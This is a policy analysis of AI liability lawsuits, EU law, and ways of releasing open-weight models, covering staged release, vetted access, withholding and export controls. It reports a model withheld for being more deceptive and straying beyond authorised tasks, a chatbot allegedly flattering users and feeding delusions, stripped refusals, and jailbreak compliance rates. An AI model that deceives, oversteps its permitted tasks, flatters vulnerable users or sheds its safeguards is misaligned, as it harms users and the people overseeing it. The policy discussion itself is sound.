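OpenAI faces many of the same claims in California. In February 2026 a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate twelve cases before a single judge as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The request for coordination covered eight of them. Five of those eight were about the deaths of users aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026). In four, the families also relied on a California law against deliberately encouraging or helping a suicide.

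The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI designed it to flatter users and rushed it out without enough testing. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees, product liability law would not apply to it. National Law Review expects that higher courts will have to settle the question. The coordination order did not address the merits of the claims, which the families were still litigating in early December.

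One of the twelve cases is closer to downstream misuse, because the victim was not the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate claims that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court, where OpenAI argued that the two suits overlapped too much. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT had encouraged self-harm or harm to others, but noted that the two questions were not necessarily the same.

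The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after mixing drugs and alcohol, claim that ChatGPT coached him on the combination. They cite a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defense that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice that* (2026). Under this law, a company can still argue that a user or a criminal was the real cause.

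OpenAI makes that argument in the suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on where and when he could find the most victims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage a crime (Fortune, 2026). In October the company asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

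The fact that the information was available elsewhere is a good argument that ChatGPT added little, but it is a weaker answer to the rest of what prosecutors describe. A customer who asks a gun-shop clerk about ammunition and then asks when a building will be most crowded gives the clerk a reason to stop helping. One family's suit includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person one knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. To win on that claim, the family would have to show that the conversations gave OpenAI reason to expect misuse, which OpenAI denies.

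Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of making false claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, after the break-in at Hugging Face. These suits focus on what the company promised and did, so the states may be able to win parts of them without tracing any particular crime to ChatGPT.

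The closest guide to how a jury might see such claims is a social media case. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and on 9 June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the child regardless of the content on it, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal.

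### What the American cases leave open

All these suits, like St. Clair's against xAI, concern services that the defendant ran itself. They leave open what would happen if a criminal downloaded a model, removed its refusals and used it to break into a hospital's network.

The hospital would first have to show that the developer owed it a duty, although the two had no relationship and the developer could not see the attack. The hospital would then have to identify something wrong with the release. Being useful to hackers is probably not a defect in a general coding model, but failing to test the model with its refusals removed might be negligent. The developer would respond that the criminal's choice, and perhaps the choice of someone who modified the model, came between the release and the harm.

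The hospital would also have to prove causation, and it might not know which model the criminal used. If three similar models were available, the developer could argue that the criminal would have done the same damage with another one. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and a court might not accept it, since the criminal did use this model. But if courts accepted it, victims could be left with only the criminal to sue, because every developer could make the same argument.

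The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits could settle whether a company has to pay for a user's violent crime when it could read the user's conversations. A win for the families might not help the hospital, because their case depends largely on what OpenAI could see. If OpenAI wins because users are held responsible for their own crimes, the ruling would also protect open-weight developers. Florida's attorney general wants a law that would make companies pay heavy fines and compensate victims when their chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

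### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union deals with prevention and compensation in separate laws. The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone gets hurt, and regulators enforce them with fines. It does not give victims a general right to compensation.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

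Open-source models are exempt from the first two basic duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model or by requiring a separate commercial licence for some uses. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which would probably disqualify the model.

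Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. Under the guidelines' rough test, a modifier normally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

Few modifiers will reach that level. Suppose the original model took 10²⁵ calculations, which makes the threshold about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the software firm in the furniture example fine-tunes 2.8 trillion parameters on 4 million tokens of business letters, it uses at most about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. That result is sensible for business letters, but someone who strips out a model's refusals also needs very little computing and would stay below the threshold despite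 making the model much more dangerous.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Compensation for defective products comes under a different law, the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the old rules probably cover that version. Lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product under those rules.

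The new directive settles that dispute by expressly including software, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

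The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable to the victim for the full damage even when somebody else's act contributed to it. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. The victim must still show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A model that leaks a customer's data in response to a cleverly worded prompt might fail this standard, while a sound coding model that a criminal uses to attack someone else's computer might well meet it.

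The directive does not cover many victims of AI misuse. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data, but only for individuals. It excludes property used solely for work, and any data used for work, even if the person also uses the data privately. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as savings lost to an AI-written scam. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of the break-in, although an injured patient might be able to. Victims it does not cover have to rely on each country's ordinary law, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to bring negligence claims over AI.

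Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Suppose a non-profit publishes a medical model for free, and a company builds it into an app that tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose. The patient can claim against the company, even if the fault was in the model, but not against the non-profit. The exemption does not cover software that a developer supplies for a price or, in most cases, in exchange for personal data. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid service, but a court could easily see this as commercial.

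A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. Unless product safety rules set another standard, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Removing a model's refusals increases a danger, and the test has no computing threshold. But a careful developer will have foreseen this change, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss, and that foresight might make it harder to treat the modifier as a new manufacturer. An open licence permits modification in advance, and courts will have to decide whether this general permission keeps modified versions within the developer's control.

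### Does uncertain liability favour closed developers?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay, argues that unclear liability puts open developers at a disadvantage. A closed developer controls how people use its model, so it can adjust when a court or regulator clarifies the rules. An open developer can't, and might be liable for modifications it never saw. The essay adds that exemptions for cheaper models end abruptly, so a developer that crosses the cost threshold faces liability of unknown size, and that the standards of reasonable care come mostly from the practices of closed companies.

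Full liability can also push developers towards closed release even when open release would be just as good for the public. In the worked example, a closed developer that charges for access might keep $8 million of the $10 million benefit. Even if it were liable for all harm, it would expect to make $1 million after paying for the precaution and the remaining harm, so it would release the model carefully. The open developer keeps only $1 million of the benefit, so it would withhold an equally valuable model.

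Yet in the American cases so far, the lawsuits have targeted closed services. The companies that run them have customers, money, and records of what their models told people, which are valuable evidence in court. Conway's ruling tied the duty of care partly to control, and under the new EU directive a manufacturer can remain liable for defects that appear later if it can still update the product. Both favour a developer that can no longer control or update a model it has released. The EU also exempts non-commercial open-source software. Present law therefore does not clearly favour closed developers, but a new rule making developers liable for everything later modifiers did would strongly favour them. Nobody has measured how often fear of liability has prevented an open release.

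Uncertainty could still discourage small developers, even when the expected cost of liability is low. Suppose a university group faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 million judgment. The expected cost is $50,000, which the group might be able to afford, but the judgment would ruin it. Insurance could replace that small chance of ruin with a yearly premium. Insurers could also reward care by charging less to developers that test how a model behaves with its refusals removed. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any claims about open-weight models, so they may charge a great deal or refuse to cover misuse.

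A cap on damages would make a developer's worst case predictable, but it could also remove the reason to take care. If the developer in the worked example could never owe more than $100 million, it would skip the $2 million precaution, which would reduce its expected damages by only $500,000. The cap would have to exceed $400 million for the precaution to pay for itself. A cap also leaves victims to bear the rest of the loss unless the government or an industry fund covers it. The new EU directive doesn't allow national laws to cap what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

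A legal safe harbour could protect developers that take specified precautions before release. Open developers could comply, since they have full control of the model until they release it. AI Frontiers does not propose a safe harbour, but it accepts that governments could require outside testing and a documented release decision for the most capable models. The list of precautions can fall out of date, however, and a developer that passed last year's test would have no financial reason to fix a danger discovered last week. The protection should end if the developer knew about a serious danger that the test had missed.

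None of these measures solves the problem of harms too large for anyone to pay for. A company can't pay more than it has, so a developer with $100 million in assets has the same weak incentive to prevent larger harms as one whose liability is capped at $100 million. Larger companies can pay for larger disasters, but a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, and even a company valued at $1 trillion would be worth far less once investors learned it was liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that they pay something for the risk before a catastrophe happens. That would help if disasters usually followed near misses that ended up in court, but a disaster could happen without any serious warning.

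## Release arrangements between fully open and fully closed

The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to release a model carefully, but no guidance on how to do so. A developer that doesn't want to publish the weights immediately can release a model in stages, check who its users are, let researchers run experiments on its servers, or wait. Governments and think tanks have proposed further arrangements for open weights. These options differ in who decides, which harm they prevent, who goes without the model, and what happens if a developer releases a dangerous model or holds back a harmless one.

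### GPT-2 and the start of staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but it did not publish the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company instead published increasingly large versions, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and, for the full model, 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so OpenAI could look for misuse of a weaker model before it released a stronger one.

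OpenAI also let four university groups study the larger versions early. A centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model, and Cornell researchers studied how easily its text could mislead people. In May the company published samples from all four versions to help others build detectors. Its staff watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussions had declined by mid-May.

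Students at two universities built their own copies of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. One student, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. By November 2019, OpenAI accepted that motivated people could reproduce its results even if it never released the full version.

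OpenAI found very little misuse. That could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February, but the first explanation seems more likely, because the company found that getting consistently convincing messages out of the model still took a lot of human supervision. However, its monitoring would mostly have caught amateurs, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and skilled criminal groups could have been using language models undetected.

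OpenAI alone chose the stages and the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Testers who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results, and a board would reduce that worry. The board could also help decide how long each stage should last. Solaiman noted in 2023 that there was no standard length, and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

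### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company wrote on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

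The delay applied only to the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai was already selling access to the model through subscriptions and its programming interface. It had also released the weights of the smaller, less capable GLM-5.3-Flash, so attackers had a useful model during the delay. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to build a working attack for $20.40.

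noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review by an Italian IT company, dates the release of the main model's weights to 25 August, three days ahead of Z.ai's deadline. The licence lets almost anyone use them. The one added condition is that a business with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before it hosts the model for others. By 2 September people had downloaded the main model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times.

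Two weeks is long enough for a developer to run safety tests, fix some weaknesses in the model's refusals, and warn the maintainers of the most exposed software. If customers are already using the hosted model, the developer can also see what they try to do with it. The developer can still call off the release during those two weeks, but not afterwards.

But two weeks is too short for most repairs. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. If it had reported them all during the delay, maintainers would have received about 170 a day. Many projects already had more reports than they could handle. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the large open-source projects he helps run keep reports secret for at most 90 days, and that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

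People then have to install the patches, as Anthropic points out on its list of reported flaws. In the earlier example, 1,000 companies use a faulty program, and half of those still unprotected install the patch every ten days. If the weights are released after a two-week delay, about 379 companies will still be exposed at release if the patch comes out on the first day, and about 758 if programmers need ten days to write it. With a 90-day delay and the same ten days of programming, only about four would still be exposed.

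Anthropic's tests in September showed that the delay had not produced strong safeguards either.

Z.ai also announced the release date before testing was over. A fixed date helps defenders plan, but testing can prevent harm only if some result would lead the developer to withhold the weights. For a model like GLM-5.3, a three-month delay, with a published list of results that would extend it, would have helped defenders much more. Z.ai would also have lost customers, and researchers who needed the weights would have had to wait. But Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication, so it would have been better to risk a short, unnecessary delay than a premature release.

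### Vetted access

Staged release usually ends with everyone getting the model, while vetted access can continue indefinitely. Anthropic uses vetted access for its Mythos models, and OpenAI uses it for GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic's admission rules and its target of replying within seven business days favour established security teams, which can prove who they are and wait for a reply. An unpaid programmer who maintains a widely used program alone may need the model more but have less evidence to support an application. Even Hugging Face was outside OpenAI's programme before the break-in.

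The government can also decide who may use a model. When it relaxed its June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. The letter covered a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). In July, after Fable 5 was available to everyone again, only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

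Foreign governments were among those left out. At a G7 lunch in June with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that an American ability to "turn off the switch" would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. *AI in the grip of state control?*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper Mint, noted that the original order also covered foreign researchers at American laboratories, although American leadership in AI was built partly on foreign talent.

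Vetting keeps a strong tool away from people who can't pass the checks, but how much harm this prevents depends on what else they can use. SecureWorld's *Alert* argued in the summer of 2026 that GLM-5.2 had already undermined the restrictions on Mythos, because anyone could download a model "in the same range". The argument was premature, because GLM-5.2 was still far behind the strongest closed models at hacking, but it became much stronger two months later with GLM-5.3. By then Anthropic's partners had already had their head start, which is a real but temporary benefit.

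If an approved customer misuses the model, the company can end their access, but it can't take back the attacks they have already built. If the company wrongly rejects someone, it can admit them later. Rejected applicants need a way to appeal, though, and admitting a small organisation later doesn't undo an attack it suffered while waiting.

A developer can sometimes check the task instead of vetting the person. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers with a GLM model. A maintainer would only have to prove control of the project, and would get a list of flaws rather than an unrestricted hacking model. This wouldn't help anyone investigate an attack, as Hugging Face had to do, but it could help many of the programmers whom vetting excludes.

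### Structured access

Vetting is one form of what Toby Shevlane called structured access. His paper *Structured Access* (2022) responded to a debate about which parts of AI research to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it.

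He illustrated the weakness of partial publication with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. The researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This limited the model to people who could find a replacement for the code, whether they planned to use it well or badly.

Structured access involves two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who can use the model and for what. They can be built into the software, as when the model refuses to give medical diagnoses, or be procedural, as when the developer turns away customers who want the model for diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from removing the use controls or building an equivalent model without them. Shevlane thought both work best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then change the rules or withdraw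 a capability that proves harmful.

Structured access could also support some of the research that ordinary hosted services prevent. Shevlane suggested letting academics test a private model's internal workings without giving them a copy of the model. A researcher might submit code that measures which parts of the model become active when it lies. The developer's server would run the code and return the measurements, but not the weights. The developer could also let researchers make approved changes to the model, such as fine-tuning it on a particular dataset, and study the result on the server.

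A limit on how much data each user can download would slow theft. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 5,600 gigabytes. If a service of this kind let each researcher download one gigabyte a day, copying a model that size through one account would take more than 15 years. But 100 accounts working together could do it in 56 days, so the developer would also have to watch for coordination.

Users can partly reproduce a model without its weights by training another one on its answers, a method called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot used this method on Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Z.ai and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can also use hosted fine-tuning to override a model's safeguards, even though the weights never leave the server.

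For research, the main drawback is that the developer controls researchers' access and could refuse an experiment likely to embarrass it. As with ordinary hosted models, the service would also limit replication and work with confidential records. In response to a similar worry about concentrated power, Shevlane said that developers could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate the developers. A university consortium, for example, could approve experiments and guarantee that a version stays available for five years. Without a guarantee of this kind, structured access is a poor substitute for weights in research that is critical of the developer.

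### Withholding by choice

A developer can also withhold a model from everyone outside the company for now. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

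OpenAI was guarding mainly against malfunction rather than misuse. Vetting customers would not have solved this, because a deceptive model could have harmed a careful hospital as easily as a careless one. Customers lost little, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Outside researchers who study deception lost the chance to examine a model that reportedly deceived more, unless OpenAI gave them access privately.

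On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Existing models stayed on sale. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

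If Anthropic's filters are too weak, the pause on releases could still prevent criminals from misusing a stronger model. It doesn't stop them from using another company's model, and honest customers may move to that company too. Anthropic also decides for itself when its filters are good enough, so outsiders have to trust its judgement, and it has a financial reason to approve them early.

Withholding a model from the public does not prevent accidents inside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff also gains an advantage over everyone else. This is one reason Anthropic's 14-day wait matters, though two weeks is a small concession. Withholding is still a reasonable response to a bad test result, as long as the company does not treat internal use as safe, because it can release the model the following week if withholding proves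 unnecessary.

### Opening models according to tested risk

None of these choices settles when a developer should publish weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose opening models only as far as tests show is safe. They complain that one company can judge a model too dangerous to open while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. For example, in 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible weapons risk in its closed model Opus 4, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. This comparison is suggestive at best, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, as Özcan and colleagues partly concede.

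Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology to define the thresholds. Most models would stay open. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, researchers could apply to download the weights, as they now apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Those without approval could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they can't take the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without them.

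Approved downloads can leak, as medical databases can, but a leaked model has wider consequences. If 500 laboratories hold a model's weights and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 39%, and one leak is enough to make the model public. Approved downloads therefore suit models whose eventual publication would be regrettable but tolerable. If publication could contribute to a pandemic, researchers should have to use the sandbox.

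The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI, published in November 2026, offers developers a similar scheme with three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody modifies the model for harm, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer should release the model in stages or restrict who gets it.
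- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release and test again.

Developers choose a zone by weighing the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society can withstand the harm. They should judge the abilities by what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model after retraining it. The thresholds should be lower for open weights than for a hosted service, because the developer can't add protections after release. So the same model might be yellow as a download but green as a hosted service, and the download might become green a year later if defences improve.

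The framework gets the most important point right by judging a model without its removable safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release, even though OpenAI had delayed it for extra testing. But the zones depend on an overall judgement with no numerical cut-off, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. The scheme is also voluntary, and its co-author Z.ai sells the models it would classify.

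Its example of good practice is Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3, which exposes a gap in the yellow zone. A staged release changes when people get the weights but does not limit what they can do with them. A model that is too risky to publish on 14 August is still too risky on 25 August unless defenders have become much stronger or tests have shown that the first judgement was wrong. The yellow zone should therefore require evidence of one or the other before the last stage.

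A developer that rates a model red by mistake can test it again and publish it later. If it rates a model green by mistake, the framework's only recommendations are for others, such as hosts, who can remove copies, and defenders, who can prepare for attacks.

### Export controls

Governments can restrict who receives a model by treating it as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule excluded models whose weights anyone could download. Such an exclusion makes practical sense because a government can't license each transfer of a file that is already on thousands of computers.

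The Trump administration's order of June 2026 applied export controls to hosted models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but "only at the right chokepoints". A government has most control over things that pass through a few companies. Before publication, it can restrict who receives the weights. After publication, it can still restrict chip sales, which matters for very large models but hardly at all for one that runs on a laptop. It can also restrict access to hosted services, as the June order did.

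Requiring a licence for open weights themselves would be much more damaging. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that such controls would do little about domestic misuse. American controls also would not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing models, so if the United States restricted only its own open models in 2026, foreign researchers would lose access to them and foreign criminals could still download GLM-5.3.

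The government issued its June order as an unpublished letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts this with ordinary rule-making, in which affected people can comment before a rule takes effect. He warns that a series of such orders can become a general policy that nobody has openly debated. The law he describes was written for handing over an identifiable item, such as a file, and it is unclear what someone exports when a model in Virginia answers a question from Delhi.

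Publishing weights may also count as speech, which the US Constitution protects. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers this unsettled but argues that any licensing scheme should include protections for speech. These could include a deadline for the government's decision, written reasons and quick court review. Such protections would be useful even if weights are not speech, because they would make it easier to correct a mistaken order before customers start looking for alternatives, as many did during the Fable 5 shutdown.

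### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against threats such as distillation. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market American think tank, proposes using this protection to get more models released. Only companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule would receive it, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

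The institute is mainly concerned about dependence on China. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The institute cites American government tests in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. It also worries about hidden sabotage, though it acknowledges there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

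Regular American releases could help honest users by giving them more choice and a schedule to plan around. They would do much less to prevent criminal use, because the safeguards behind the 8% figure would not last long in a downloadable model, as the altered versions of gpt-oss show.

The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would qualify. They must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals could copy the company's best work. The best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so an American company that published its year-old models would be offering something weaker than what people could already download. Publishing a six-month-old model might attract users and add fairly little risk, since similar open models existed. But a model that is ordinary at hacking could still be dangerous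 in biology.

A promised schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, because a company that needs to publish by June to keep its legal protection will want them to approve something by then. The deal should therefore let a company miss a date without penalty when its model fails, but require it to offer a weaker model instead. It should also limit the protection to cooperation on security, so that companies can't use it to agree on prices. If the evaluators approve a dangerous model, Congress can end the company's protection, but no one can recall the model once it is published.

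### The arrangements compared

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers makes mistakes easier to correct, but leaves more power with the developer or its government. Arrangements that end in publishing the weights give up that power permanently. For a model whose dangers are still uncertain, it makes sense to start with a reversible arrangement, provided that someone other than the developer can challenge a refusal of access.

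| Arrangement | Who decides | Harm it can prevent | Who goes without | If the decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | Attacks during the delay, and later ones if defenders use the time | Everyone except early partners, for weeks or months | The developer can stop between stages, but can't recall published weights |
| Vetted access | The developer, sometimes with a government | Misuse by people who can't pass the checks, until a similar model is public | People without recognised credentials or in the wrong country | The developer can expel or admit people, but can't undo attacks |
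| Structured research access | The developer, unless it hands the decision to another body | Copying and unapproved changes to the model | Researchers with confidential data or experiments the service doesn't allow | The developer can change the rules, but can't undo distillation |
| Voluntary withholding | The developer | Public misuse and malfunction, but not accidents inside the company | Everyone outside the company | The developer can release the model later |
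| Opening by tested risk | The developer under Z.ai's framework; public institutes would set thresholds under Özcan and colleagues' proposal | Publication of models that fail the tests | The public, for models above the threshold | A wrongly withheld model can open later; a wrongly published one can't close |
| Export controls | A government | Foreign access to hosted models, unpublished weights and chips | Foreign users, including honest ones | The government can lift the order, but customers may not return |
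| Antitrust protection for open releases | Companies that accept the deal, and independent evaluators | Dependence on Chinese models, but little criminal misuse | The public, for the newest models, which can stay closed | Congress can end the protection, but nobody can recall the weights |

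## Why agreement on the problem has not produced an agreed remedy

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter in protest. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, lists 25 companies and other organisations as signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July.

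| Point | Signatories of the letter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The developer loses control of them, and altered versions are hard to trace | Nobody can withdraw them, and it is very hard to add safeguards or monitor use |
| Benefits | Wider access, more competition, and customers who control their own data and costs | Mostly agrees, and calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" |
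| A ban on open weights | The wrong response to the risks | Has never asked for one; criminals would ignore a ban on business use |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Attackers may well gain more, especially in biology |
| Better safeguards | More people can examine an open model and improve its safeguards | Doubts that openness necessarily makes this easier |
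| Testing before release | In favour of testing, but asks for no legal requirement | Should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Distillation (training a model on another's answers) | A normal technique; narrow laws should deal with unlawful copying | Agrees about narrow laws, and wants a crackdown on copying at industrial scale |
| Chip sales to China | No position | Should stop for powerful chips |

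The two sides agree about the ban that started the argument. They disagree mainly about who gains from wide access and whether testing should be compulsory.

A testing rule that treats open and closed models equally could still affect them very unequally. Suppose an open-weight model and a hosted one contain equally detailed information about dangerous viruses, and both refuse to discuss them. The hosted model's developer can count its refusals and filters in the test because it controls them. The open-weight developer can't, because anyone can remove them, so its model may fail where the hosted one passes. Amodei could say that the test had worked, while a signatory could say that the government had banned the best open models under another name. Both sides can therefore oppose a ban and still disagree about whether a particular rule amounts to one.

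The signatories also rely heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it. The comparison works for flaws that hurt the person running the model, such as a tendency to leak data, because that person will want the repaired version. It fails for misuse. If researchers discover that a model gives good advice on making weapons, the developer can publish a safer one, but people who want the advice will keep the old one.

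### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, whoever trained them, and would lose business if chip sales were restricted as Amodei wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Manhattan Institute points out that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can charge for running models that somebody else paid to train.

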